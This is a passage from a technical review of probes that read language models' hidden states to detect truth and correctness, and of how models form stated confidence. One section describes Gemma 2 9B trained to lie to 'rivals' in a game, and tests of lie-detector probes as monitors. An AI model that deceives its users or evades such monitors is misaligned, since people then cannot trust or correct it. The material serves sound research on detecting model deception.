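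The sorting method accounts for part of this result, because it selected wrong answers that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct ones do. These errors therefore already resembled correct answers on one internal measure. But the researchers found the same resemblance when they disturbed the hidden states directly, a test the sorting had not used. The errors also matter in practice because they are concentrated among popular subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed group of subjects and 1% of those about the least-viewed.

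### Question difficulty

A probe that only detects hard questions can score well on answers to different questions, so Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Kirin ran both kinds of test, across questions and within the same question, on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same layers four times on every token. The model worked on logic puzzles, and a probe was applied to its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer.

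On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. But a predictor using only prompt length and the number of proof steps, with no access to the model, reached 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and fixed most of the analysis in advance. On these, token probabilities combined with six facts about each puzzle gave 0.681, and hidden states alone gave 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the token probabilities and puzzle facts raised the AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

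Difficulty still did not fully explain the probe's results. Kirin took pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle. On 73 held-out pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. After seeing this result, he also found that the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier in the text in 78% of all 237 such pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer concluded earlier and in 52% of the others, so it may detect that the model is about to answer too soon. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75% of the held-out pairs. On school maths problems, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

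### Another model's hidden states

If a question is hard for all models, a probe on any model's hidden states should be able to detect that. *Masked by Consensus* tests this by using one model's hidden states, after it has read a question, to predict whether another model will answer that question correctly. The main comparison uses Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On ordinary test sets, a probe on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over a probe on another model's states. The models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a sign that one model will fail is usually a sign that the others will too.

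The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, own-model probes now did better than probes on other models. With the larger Qwen3-32B included, their AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 higher, averaged over layers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they did slightly worse than the best probe on another model.

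The factual lead is statistically significant, but the signal is weak. The published differences imply that own-model probes had an AUROC below 0.6 on these factual questions. These questions are hard to predict because they lie near the edge of what the models know. The probes also read only the question, so the result provides little evidence about probes that read a finished answer.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, used a similar baseline for models that process images. They tested whether a linear probe, reading the hidden states before the model attempts any question, can predict the model's accuracy under conditions such as low resolution or blur. To remove shared difficulty, they subtracted what the other models' average accuracy predicts and correlated what was left. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the probe reached a correlation of +0.44.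 Probes on the hidden states of two other models reached +0.35 and +0.33 when predicting GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the other two models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, the probe showed no clear correlation even when it read the model's own states.

These probes predicted accuracy on whole groups of questions, and each had only about 70 conditions to learn from. Kim and Moon did find information specific to each model once it began answering. The average probability that a model gave to its own answers on five questions of the same kind followed its particular weaknesses (+0.26 on average across 26 models), while other models' answer probabilities did not (−0.01). Information about whether a particular model will succeed may therefore appear mostly while it is answering, which favours probes that read the answer over probes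 that read the question.

### Falsehoods nobody would write

Azaria and Mitchell created their false statements by swapping in random properties, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced their results and then made the falsehoods harder to detect. For each true statement, they used the tested model to score every alternative by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. They kept facts whose true version was among the most likely tenth and drew a false version from the alternatives that were about as likely as the true one or more likely.

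They also built a test from the models' own answers. They asked each model the Wikipedia questions in TriviaQA's validation set ten times, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. They kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. The table gives accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Test statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 83% | 71% |
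| Plausible falsehoods | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

The probe scored about six points lower on plausible falsehoods, so implausibility explains only a small part of its original success. Probes trained on the easy falsehoods did nearly as well on plausible ones as probes trained on plausible ones. The wording of the original statements alone was little help, since a classifier on the hidden states of BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%.

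Probe performance falls more on the models' own answers, and a new cut-off did not reverse this. Servedio and colleagues conclude that such probes are inadequate for checking a model's own output. Their test is severe because the model wavers on every question they selected and gives both right and wrong answers to each, so the probe can't succeed by detecting which questions are difficult. They also read the last token, as Azaria and Mitchell did, whereas Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal in the words that give the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers to the same question and found a clear advantage for the probe, so the failure may depend on the model, the token and the training data.

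### Honest and dishonest contexts

In most training data for truth probes, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates the two. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that the probe cannot rely on the letter.

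Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. He then fitted a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. At the last layer, its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

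The labels explain the collapse. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every trial, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With a rival they are opposites. Any ranking that is right about one is equally wrong about the other, and the two AUROCs must add up to 1:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit)

A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore also a probe for the prescribed answer that scores 0.994. We cannot tell from the data from allies whether it detects truth or the prescribed answer.

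What a probe detects can also change when a researcher refits it. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions about deceiving rivals, fitted a new probe for each instruction, and compared these with one fixed probe. Under one instruction, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

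The experiment's prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The result still shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that the hidden states no longer encode truth.

A probe may also detect the role a model is playing instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the same character's prompt produced both true and false answers. A probe that detects only the character could still appear to detect truth if all the false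 answers came from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant.

### Errors that a confidence probe misses

A probe trained on the final outcome may also detect some kinds of error much better than others. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. They sampled several continuations from many points along each solution and counted how often the model still reached the right answer.

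This separated three situations. In some, the model had almost no chance of succeeding from the start. In others, it could have succeeded from any point but happened to fail. In the rest, it had a chance until one step, such as a sign error, after which almost every continuation failed.

The confidence probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states step by step and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step, compared with 47% of those that could still have succeeded. It missed hopeless problems about as often as single-step failures. The gap between 81% and 47% shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the solution, the position of the answer, the difficulty of the problem and the chance of success at the start.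 In the smaller model, the remaining gap was below the minimum size the researchers had set in advance for an effect.

One possible explanation is that the probe responds to signs of hesitation, which a model may not show once it has committed to a wrong path. Eleven features of the text, including how often the model checks or retracts its work, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both.

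The blind spot does not seem to be a fixed property of the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the restarted solutions as labels. The first probe scored a single-step failure above a recoverable one 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not fully explain the difference in results.

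### What the better experiments rule out

The logic task of Villuri and colleagues provides the best evidence that probes don't just read vocabulary or a learned template. Their probe still worked on false conclusions that reused the words of the true ones, and on proof structures absent from its training data. But the task tests whether a conclusion follows from a text, not whether a remembered fact is true.

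Results from text-only baselines are mixed. In the question-only study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the baseline beat the probe on trivia for most models, but not on cities or sums. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their probe with a text-only classifier, and such a classifier might itself know the facts.

That possibility makes strong text baselines hard to interpret. A large model that reads the answer and judges it correctly is also using truth. A tie with it shows that the probe has found no information specific to the model it reads, but the probe may still be detecting truth rather than a shallow cue. A tie with word counts or page views is stronger evidence against the probe detecting truth, because neither can be used to check a fact. None of these studies controls for recall strength, difficulty, wording and context at the same time, so a probe that passes one test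 may still rely on a cue that another would expose.

### Controls to look for

Some checks are cheap enough to expect from any study that claims a probe detects truth:

- The study should split the data by question or source fact, and it should vary the order of any candidates the probe compares. Kirin found that a scorer tested with the better answer always in first place had learned to favour that position.
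- It should report how often the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one to the same question, as well as the AUROC over all questions.
- The text baseline should be a strong one. On Kirin's first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC of 0.758 was well ahead of a word-frequency classifier at 0.641, but a fine-tuned language model reading the same text reached 0.770.
- For claims about what a particular model knows, another model's hidden states should serve as a baseline, including on questions where the two models disagree.
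- The false items should include plausible errors and the model's own mistakes, with separate results for confident errors and errors about well-known subjects.
- The training data should include settings in which the true answer differs from the expected one. When a study compares prompts or versions of a model, it should also apply one fixed probe to all of them.
- The researchers should state in advance how large a lead they will count. Subhnil and colleagues required 0.05 in AUROC over the best baseline without hidden states, and their confidence probe's lead over the text features was real but fell short of that.

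## At which layers and tokens is the signal strongest?

When the researcher supplies the text, probes on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters are usually most accurate between a fifth and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and often slightly less accurate in the last layers. The range is wide because the best layer depends on the task, the token the probe reads and how each study chooses the layer.

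### How a layer profile is made

A layer profile plots probe performance against depth. Researchers make one by training a separate probe on each layer's hidden state at the same token in each text. All the probes are trained on the same texts and labels, so a difference between two of them comes from either the layer or chance.

Choosing the best layer requires items outside the training and test data, such as the separate questions that Gekhman and colleagues set aside. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest test score, that score will be too high. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of 29 layers, and chance shifts each measurement with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 29 independent measurements would then average about 74%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small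 Language Models* warns that a lead of a couple of points over a text-only baseline may come from this selection effect alone.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They chose each model's layer by its average score on the held-out parts of the data and reported results on those same parts, which can inflate scores. They found almost no inflation in a stricter check that chose settings using only the training data, but the paper lists only the number of dimensions, not the layer, among the settings searched. The general shape of the layer profiles is probably reliable, because the differences between layers are large. In one model, AUROC was 0.52 at the first layer and 0.92 at the best one. The exact position and height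 of each peak are less certain.

### What a profile can hide

Probe accuracy is sometimes nearly the same across many layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* therefore reports a range of layers, including every layer with accuracy within one standard deviation of the best. When the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer obscure questions correctly, that range covered nearly the whole network, so the position of the top-scoring layer isn't informative. Small differences between papers in the depth of the best layer also mean little, because researchers number layers differently. Cho and colleagues place the best layer of Mistral 7B at both 72% and 75% of its depth, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one.

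The best layer can also depend on what the probe predicts. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B could detect from the early layers onward whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, which is easy because nearly all such questions mention a year. Accuracy at predicting a correct answer peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up rose all the way to the last layer.

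A high score at an early layer may have little to do with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave statements to four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes at every layer on the hidden state at the final full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so it ranked almost every false one above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. From the middle layers on, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

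The researchers tracked this change by comparing two directions, one that separates true from false regardless of wording and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the reversing one. Bürger and colleagues had earlier proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues argue that this proposal describes the transition, because it was based on layer 12 alone.

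A probe's accuracy can be flat across layers because the hidden state was read at the wrong token. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each, and read the hidden state at that token. On Qwen2 1.5B, the probe's accuracy was 50% at every layer. But Qwen2 splits several of the answers into multiple tokens, so the recorded hidden state belonged to only part of the answer. The flat accuracy is probably due to this error rather than to the model being too small to distinguish the answers.

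### The profiles side by side

One of the studies chose its layer without training a probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, computed a ratio for each layer,

R = (‖μ_T − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²) / (V_T + V_F)

where μ_T and μ_F are the average hidden states of true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and V_T and V_F are the variances within the two groups. The ratio is high when the groups lie far apart compared with their own spread. In Llama 3.1 8B it peaked at layer 12, counting from zero. Bao and colleagues also name layer 12 as the best for Llama 2 7B, but there the ratio had a clear peak for only one of the six topics, translations from Spanish to English. On the other topics it showed little separation at any layer. The ratio also counts spread in every direction, whereas a probe can ignore directions that don't help, so the two methods need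 not choose the same layer.

Depths in the table are shares of all layers, and a dash stands where there is no figure to compare.

| Study and models | What the probe judges | Token read | Best depth | Fall by the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, three GPT-2 models, 0.1–0.8B | Supplied answers, TruthfulQA | Last token of the answer | 100% | None |
| Cho and colleagues, eight newer models, 1–14B | Supplied answers, TruthfulQA | Last token of the answer | 46–75% | 0.05 in AUROC (Llama 3.1 8B) |
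| Marín, six models, 1–13B | Supplied one-token answers | The answer | 21–52% | 0.07–0.12 in accuracy |
| Bao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Supplied statements | Last token of the statement | About 40%, by variance ratio | – |
| Poulis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Supplied facts about cities | Final full stop | Near-perfect from early layers | – |
| Poulis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Supplied sums and counts | Final full stop | Middle to late layers | – |
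| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, Qwen3-1.7B | Whether the model's own answer will be correct | Last token before the answer | Middle layers | – |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, Qwen3-1.7B | Whether the model will refuse or invent | Last token before the answer | 100% | None |

### Why the best layer moves

Model size cannot explain all of this variation, because the best layer differs even among the three studies that used Llama 3.1 8B. Single facts were almost perfectly separable from layer 4, the variance ratio peaked at layer 12, and the probe on TruthfulQA did best at layer 16. For equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but worked well at layer 25.

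Poulis and colleagues attribute the signal's late rise for arithmetic to the work involved. A model can retrieve a fact about a city in one step, but it must calculate a sum before it can check one, and other research places such calculation in the middle to late layers. Their counting task supports this explanation. Checking a claim that exactly two of two listed cities are in France takes only two separate facts, and true and false claims of this kind became separable as early as single facts did. With three or more cities, the model has to count, and the signal appeared late, with the best AUROC falling from about 1.0 to about 0.8. True and false equations with two or three operations were still largely mixed together at layer 25.

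The best layer may also depend on model size, but the evidence is weak. Cho and colleagues report that it moves earlier as models grow, because their GPT-2 models peak at the end and the rest do not. All their models below one billion parameters are GPT-2 models, released in 2019 and never trained to follow instructions, while all the larger ones are newer and instruction-tuned, so the difference may not be due to size. The larger models show no steady trend, with the best depth at 56% for one billion parameters, 46% for three billion, 75% for both seven-billion models and 69% for 14 billion. Marín's Llama models of 1, 3 and 13 billion parameters show no steady trend either, peaking at 41%, 45% and 35% depth, although their peak accuracy rose with size from 74% to 85%.

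The direction that separates true from false also changes with depth, so a probe trained at one layer may fail at another. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for single facts pointed in different directions in the early layers and in much more similar directions in the later ones. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found a similar pattern when they added background text to prompts that told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement. They took the difference between the hidden states that led to a true completion and those that led to a false one. The differences with and without background text were almost at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones.

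Most of these profiles describe text that the researcher supplied, and they may not hold for answers the model writes. Cho and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, whose multiple-choice answers can be marked without judgment. At layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. They used the same layer and classifier for both, so another layer might suit the model's own answers better. Still, the drop is large enough that a profile made from supplied answers is a poor guide to where a monitor should read a model in use.

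### Before, at and after the answer

A probe at the end of the question comes before the answer, so it can only predict whether the model will succeed, from the question's difficulty or from signs that the model recognises the subject. The question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and the probes on Qwen3-1.7B above both worked this way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* therefore limits its weak result on correctness to the state before the answer, and suggests probing the exact answer tokens next.

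Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, where the hidden state can reflect how well the answer fits the question. The signal is harder to read at the end of the response, perhaps because the model is by then finishing its sentence.

A truth signal can remain after the end of a statement but point in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the hidden state at the colon. For single facts, the truth direction there was almost at right angles to the one at the end of the bare statement. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. When they kept the question but removed "Answer" and read the end of the statement, the direction was close to the original. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence but keeping "Answer:" also shifted the direction, though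 less. Most of the change therefore seems to depend on reading a point where the model is about to reply. A probe trained on plain statements can fail there, and for single facts its performance dropped sharply at some layers.

None of the studies in the table compares token positions before, inside and after a model's own answer on the same items. The first token after the answer is a plausible place for the strongest signal, because by then the model has processed its whole answer but has not started on anything else.

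### What the fall after the peak suggests

Adarsh and colleagues cite earlier work for the usual explanation, that the middle layers represent meaning and the later layers shift toward predicting the next token. The word after a statement rarely depends on whether the statement was true, so predicting it doesn't require the later layers to keep truth easy to read.

The refusal probe fits this explanation, because refusing does determine the next word. When *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* passed the probe's direction through Qwen3-1.7B's unembedding matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the word that opens refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The refusal signal was strongest in the last layer. In Mistral 7B, Cho and colleagues estimated that the hidden states varied along about 25 dimensions at layer 25 and more than 80 in the last few layers, an expansion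 they attribute to preparation for output. Their probe worked best at layer 23, before this expansion.

When probe accuracy falls, the information may still be available at another token or in a form that a linear probe misses, so the fall does not prove that the model has discarded it.

The probe may also be part of the problem, because extra dimensions add noise when labels are limited. When Cho and colleagues let a probe on GPT-2 use 32 dimensions instead of 3, its AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.621, although the model was the same. An expansion in the last layers could lower a probe's score in the same way.

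The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Marín's probes lost 0.07 to 0.12 in accuracy. Peak accuracy varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between test folds, but the fall appeared in all six models, so it is probably not due to chance. Within a single subject area, however, Marín reports AUROC close to 1 from the early middle layers onward.

### Decodable at one depth, visible in the output at another

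The layer where a probe does best need not be the layer where truth begins to affect the output. To compare the two, Marín applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at every layer, a method known as the logit lens, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. After the incorrect answer, he computed

κ = p(correct token) / (p(correct token) + p(incorrect token))

A value of 0.5 means no preference, and lower values mean that the model favours the incorrect token it has just read.

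| Model | Best depth for the probe | Depth where κ is lowest | Lowest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 35% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 91% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 93% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 100% | 0.08 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 21% | 88% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 87% | 0.25 |

In every model, the output scores came to favor one token 44 to 67 percentage points of depth after the probe peaked. Despite the study's title, a κ of 0.08 means that the model gave the incorrect token about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one. Marín leaves open whether this late preference is a reaction to the error or a tendency to favor whatever token the model received. Using an unrelated word as the answer would distinguish the two explanations, but he has not run that test.

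He also looked for a single layer that decides the outcome by taking the hidden state at one layer from the run with the correct answer and putting it into the run with the incorrect one. In LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B, no layer consistently restored the correct token, not even the layers where the probe did best.

The logit lens measures a preference between two tokens, which is not the same as the answer a model gives when asked about truth. Adarsh and colleagues came closer to measuring that answer by checking whether changes in their truth directions matched changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False". They found some correlations, but none held across models and datasets.

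Cho and colleagues compared their classifier with P(True) on four sets of questions. They used Qwen2-7B and scored each answer by whether its hidden state was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect answers.

| Questions | Classifier on hidden states | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.967 | 0.952 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.914 | 0.925 |
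| TruthfulQA | 0.929 | 0.477 |

Correctness was about equally decodable in all four, but on TruthfulQA the model's own judgment was no better than guessing. A separate run of P(True) on those questions gave 0.64, so the gap depends partly on the setup, but it remains large. The depth at which a signal is decodable therefore does not determine whether the model can report it. Qwen2-7B's own judgment was about as good as the hidden-state classifier on ordinary questions, and the classifier did better only on questions chosen to elicit misconceptions.

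## How does the signal become a stated confidence?

A model that writes "Almost certain" below its answer might judge the answer at that moment, or it might retrieve a judgment it made while finishing the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) test which of these happens in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They conclude that Gemma mostly retrieves the earlier judgment.

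### A prompt that separates judging from retrieving

Their prompt shows Gemma a trivia question and the short answer it gave earlier. After a newline, the prompt asks Gemma to place the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and it ends with "Confidence:". The newline is the post-answer token. The final colon is the rating token, because Gemma computes the first word of its rating from the colon's last hidden state.

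A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the newline is the same whatever text follows. If changing that state changes the rating, Gemma must have stored something there before the request for a rating. This could be a judgment of the answer or just a copy of it.

Gemma answered 77% of 7,858 questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

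### Steering, patching, ablation and swapping

The researchers took the 25 answers that Gemma rated highest and the 25 it rated lowest, all of them correct. To get a steering direction, they subtracted the low-rated group's average hidden state from the high-rated group's, at one token and one layer. Adding a small amount of this direction at the post-answer token raised the rating on new questions, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 for the post-answer token and at layers 30 to 35 for the rating token. The same procedure had no effect at the token right after the post-answer token, which served as a control.

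Patching tests whether a single hidden state can restore the rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original hidden state at one token and one layer, leaving everything else corrupted. Doing this at the post-answer token restored 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while the control token restored none. Patching the rating token restored almost all of it after layer 30, which is unsurprising because the output comes directly from that token.

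For the reverse test, ablation, the researchers replaced the post-answer hidden state with an average over confident and unconfident answers. The ratings changed on only some questions, most often when the replacement was at layer 25, so other routes must carry part of the information.

All three results could also arise if the post-answer token held a copy of the answer rather than a judgment of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions. When a question with a high rating received the post-answer state from a question with a low one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised low ratings. Swapping between questions with the same rating, which disturbs the content just as much, did not produce these shifts. The effect peaked at layer 26. Since the receiving question and its answer stayed the same, the swap must have transferred something about confidence.

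### Blocking the routes between tokens

Attention blocking shows which tokens pass the information on. The researchers set the attention from one token to another to zero and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. Blocking the rating token's attention to the control token changed about 10% of ratings, so only larger effects count as evidence that a token passes the information on.

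| Prompt | Attention removed | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | Rating token to question and answer | about 10% |
| Ten classes | Rating token to post-answer token | no more than the control |
| Ten classes | All later tokens to post-answer token | 20% |
| Ten classes | All later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| Ten classes | All later tokens except the post-answer token to the answer | 40% |
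| Short, 0–9 | Rating token to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short, 0–9 | Rating token to post-answer token | about 21% |
| Short, 0–9 | Post-answer token to the answer | about 20% |

With the short prompt, the post-answer token's attention to the answer mattered most at layers 22 to 28, and the rating token's attention to the post-answer token mattered most at layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the post-answer token and then to the rating. The direct link from the post-answer token to the rating token appeared only with the short prompt. In the longer prompt, more than a hundred tokens lie between the two, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that any of them can relay the judgment.

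In the table, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could read the answer, and 40% still changed when only the post-answer token could read it. The ratings therefore depend partly on tokens inside the request reading the answer directly, which is closer to judging on demand. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route, not the only one.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, with a 0–100 rating scale, and on questions from mathematics and general academic subjects. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked at the post-answer token, but ablating it had no effect. Information about confidence had also built up along the written reasoning, so it could still reach the rating token from there.

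### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

The post-answer token carries information about Gemma's confidence beyond how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities of each answer in six ways, including the mean, the lowest and the first. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in the confidence ratings, and adding the post-answer hidden state at layer 40 explained another 38%. Interventions on the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, did not change the rating, so Gemma's confidence is not just a readout of whatever made it choose the answer.

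This extra information doesn't make the rating more accurate. The answer's mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the rating. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests that the extra information may reflect whether the model would commit to the answer. It asked four models to rate an answer and later to decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC across eight combinations of model and question set. Token probabilities mostly predicted both about equally well.

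A probe could also decode confidence and correctness at tokens where steering and patching had no effect, including the control token. So a probe's success at a token doesn't show that the model uses the information there.

### Why late layers are out of reach

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that in any standard transformer, a token at a given layer can read earlier tokens only as they stood at lower layers. If Gemma finishes a judgment at layer 25, the rating token can read it from layer 26 onwards, which leaves more than 30 layers to turn it into words. If Gemma finished the judgment at layer 58, the rating token would have only the last few layers to use it, and no later token can read the state after the last layer. Only the token that the model writes goes back to the first layer, and a choice among 262,144 possible tokens carries at most 18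 bits. The model can still get around the limit by writing "I'm not sure", because the written words pass through every layer again. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues in which models answering two-step questions sometimes worked out the first step too deep in the network to complete the second. Feeding the late hidden state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. A probe can read any layer, so part of its advantage may come from layers that the rating token can't use. The 38% above comes from layer 40, which is higher than the layers where the rating token does most of its reading.

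### What the rating leaves out

If the stored judgment is richer than the rating, it should predict other model behavior. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw its answer, judged whether it was correct (Y or N), and then gave a second answer. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state after the first answer in the Y/N prompt, before the request to check that answer.

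The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best combination of signals from the model's behaviour, such as its stated confidence and the log-probability of its answer.

| What is predicted | Gemma, behaviour | Gemma, probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, behaviour | Qwen 2.5 7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's Y/N verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
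| Whether the second answer is right, among wrong answers the model changed | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not the truth. Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, and a perfect predictor of the verdict would repeat those mistakes. The baseline of 0.908 even includes whether the answer was correct, which Gemma could not look up. The probe's score also correlated at 0.91 with the margin between Y and N, so Gemma's verdict was largely determined before the request to check appeared.

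The verdict therefore reflects most of the stored judgment, and the confidence rating reflects less of it. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because the hidden state and the verdict come from the same run of the model, while the rating comes from a separate prompt. In the earlier study, Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two prompts correlated at only 0.63. Even a rating that perfectly matched the stored judgment in its own prompt would lose some predictive power if that judgment varied between prompts.

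Predicting which errors Gemma can fix from its hidden state is the more interesting result, because stated confidence and the Y/N margin did little better than guessing, but it is also the weaker one. It rests on 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of them successfully, and the score of 0.614 is modest. A classifier that saw only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right. If that figure covers the same 856 cases, the hidden state adds little there. Scores were much higher, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma corrected wrong answers supplied by the researchers, but success on that task is easier to predict because Gemma had often answered the same question correctly before.

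Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored judgment causes the verdict. They used d′ to measure how well Gemma's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. This measure ignores any general preference for Y and is zero when the verdicts carry no information. Corrupting the answer's tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer hidden state at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. Ablating that state alone had no effect, but the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when the researchers ablated only the answer's last token and 0.31 when they ablated both that token and the post-answer token.

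### Inflation at the rating token

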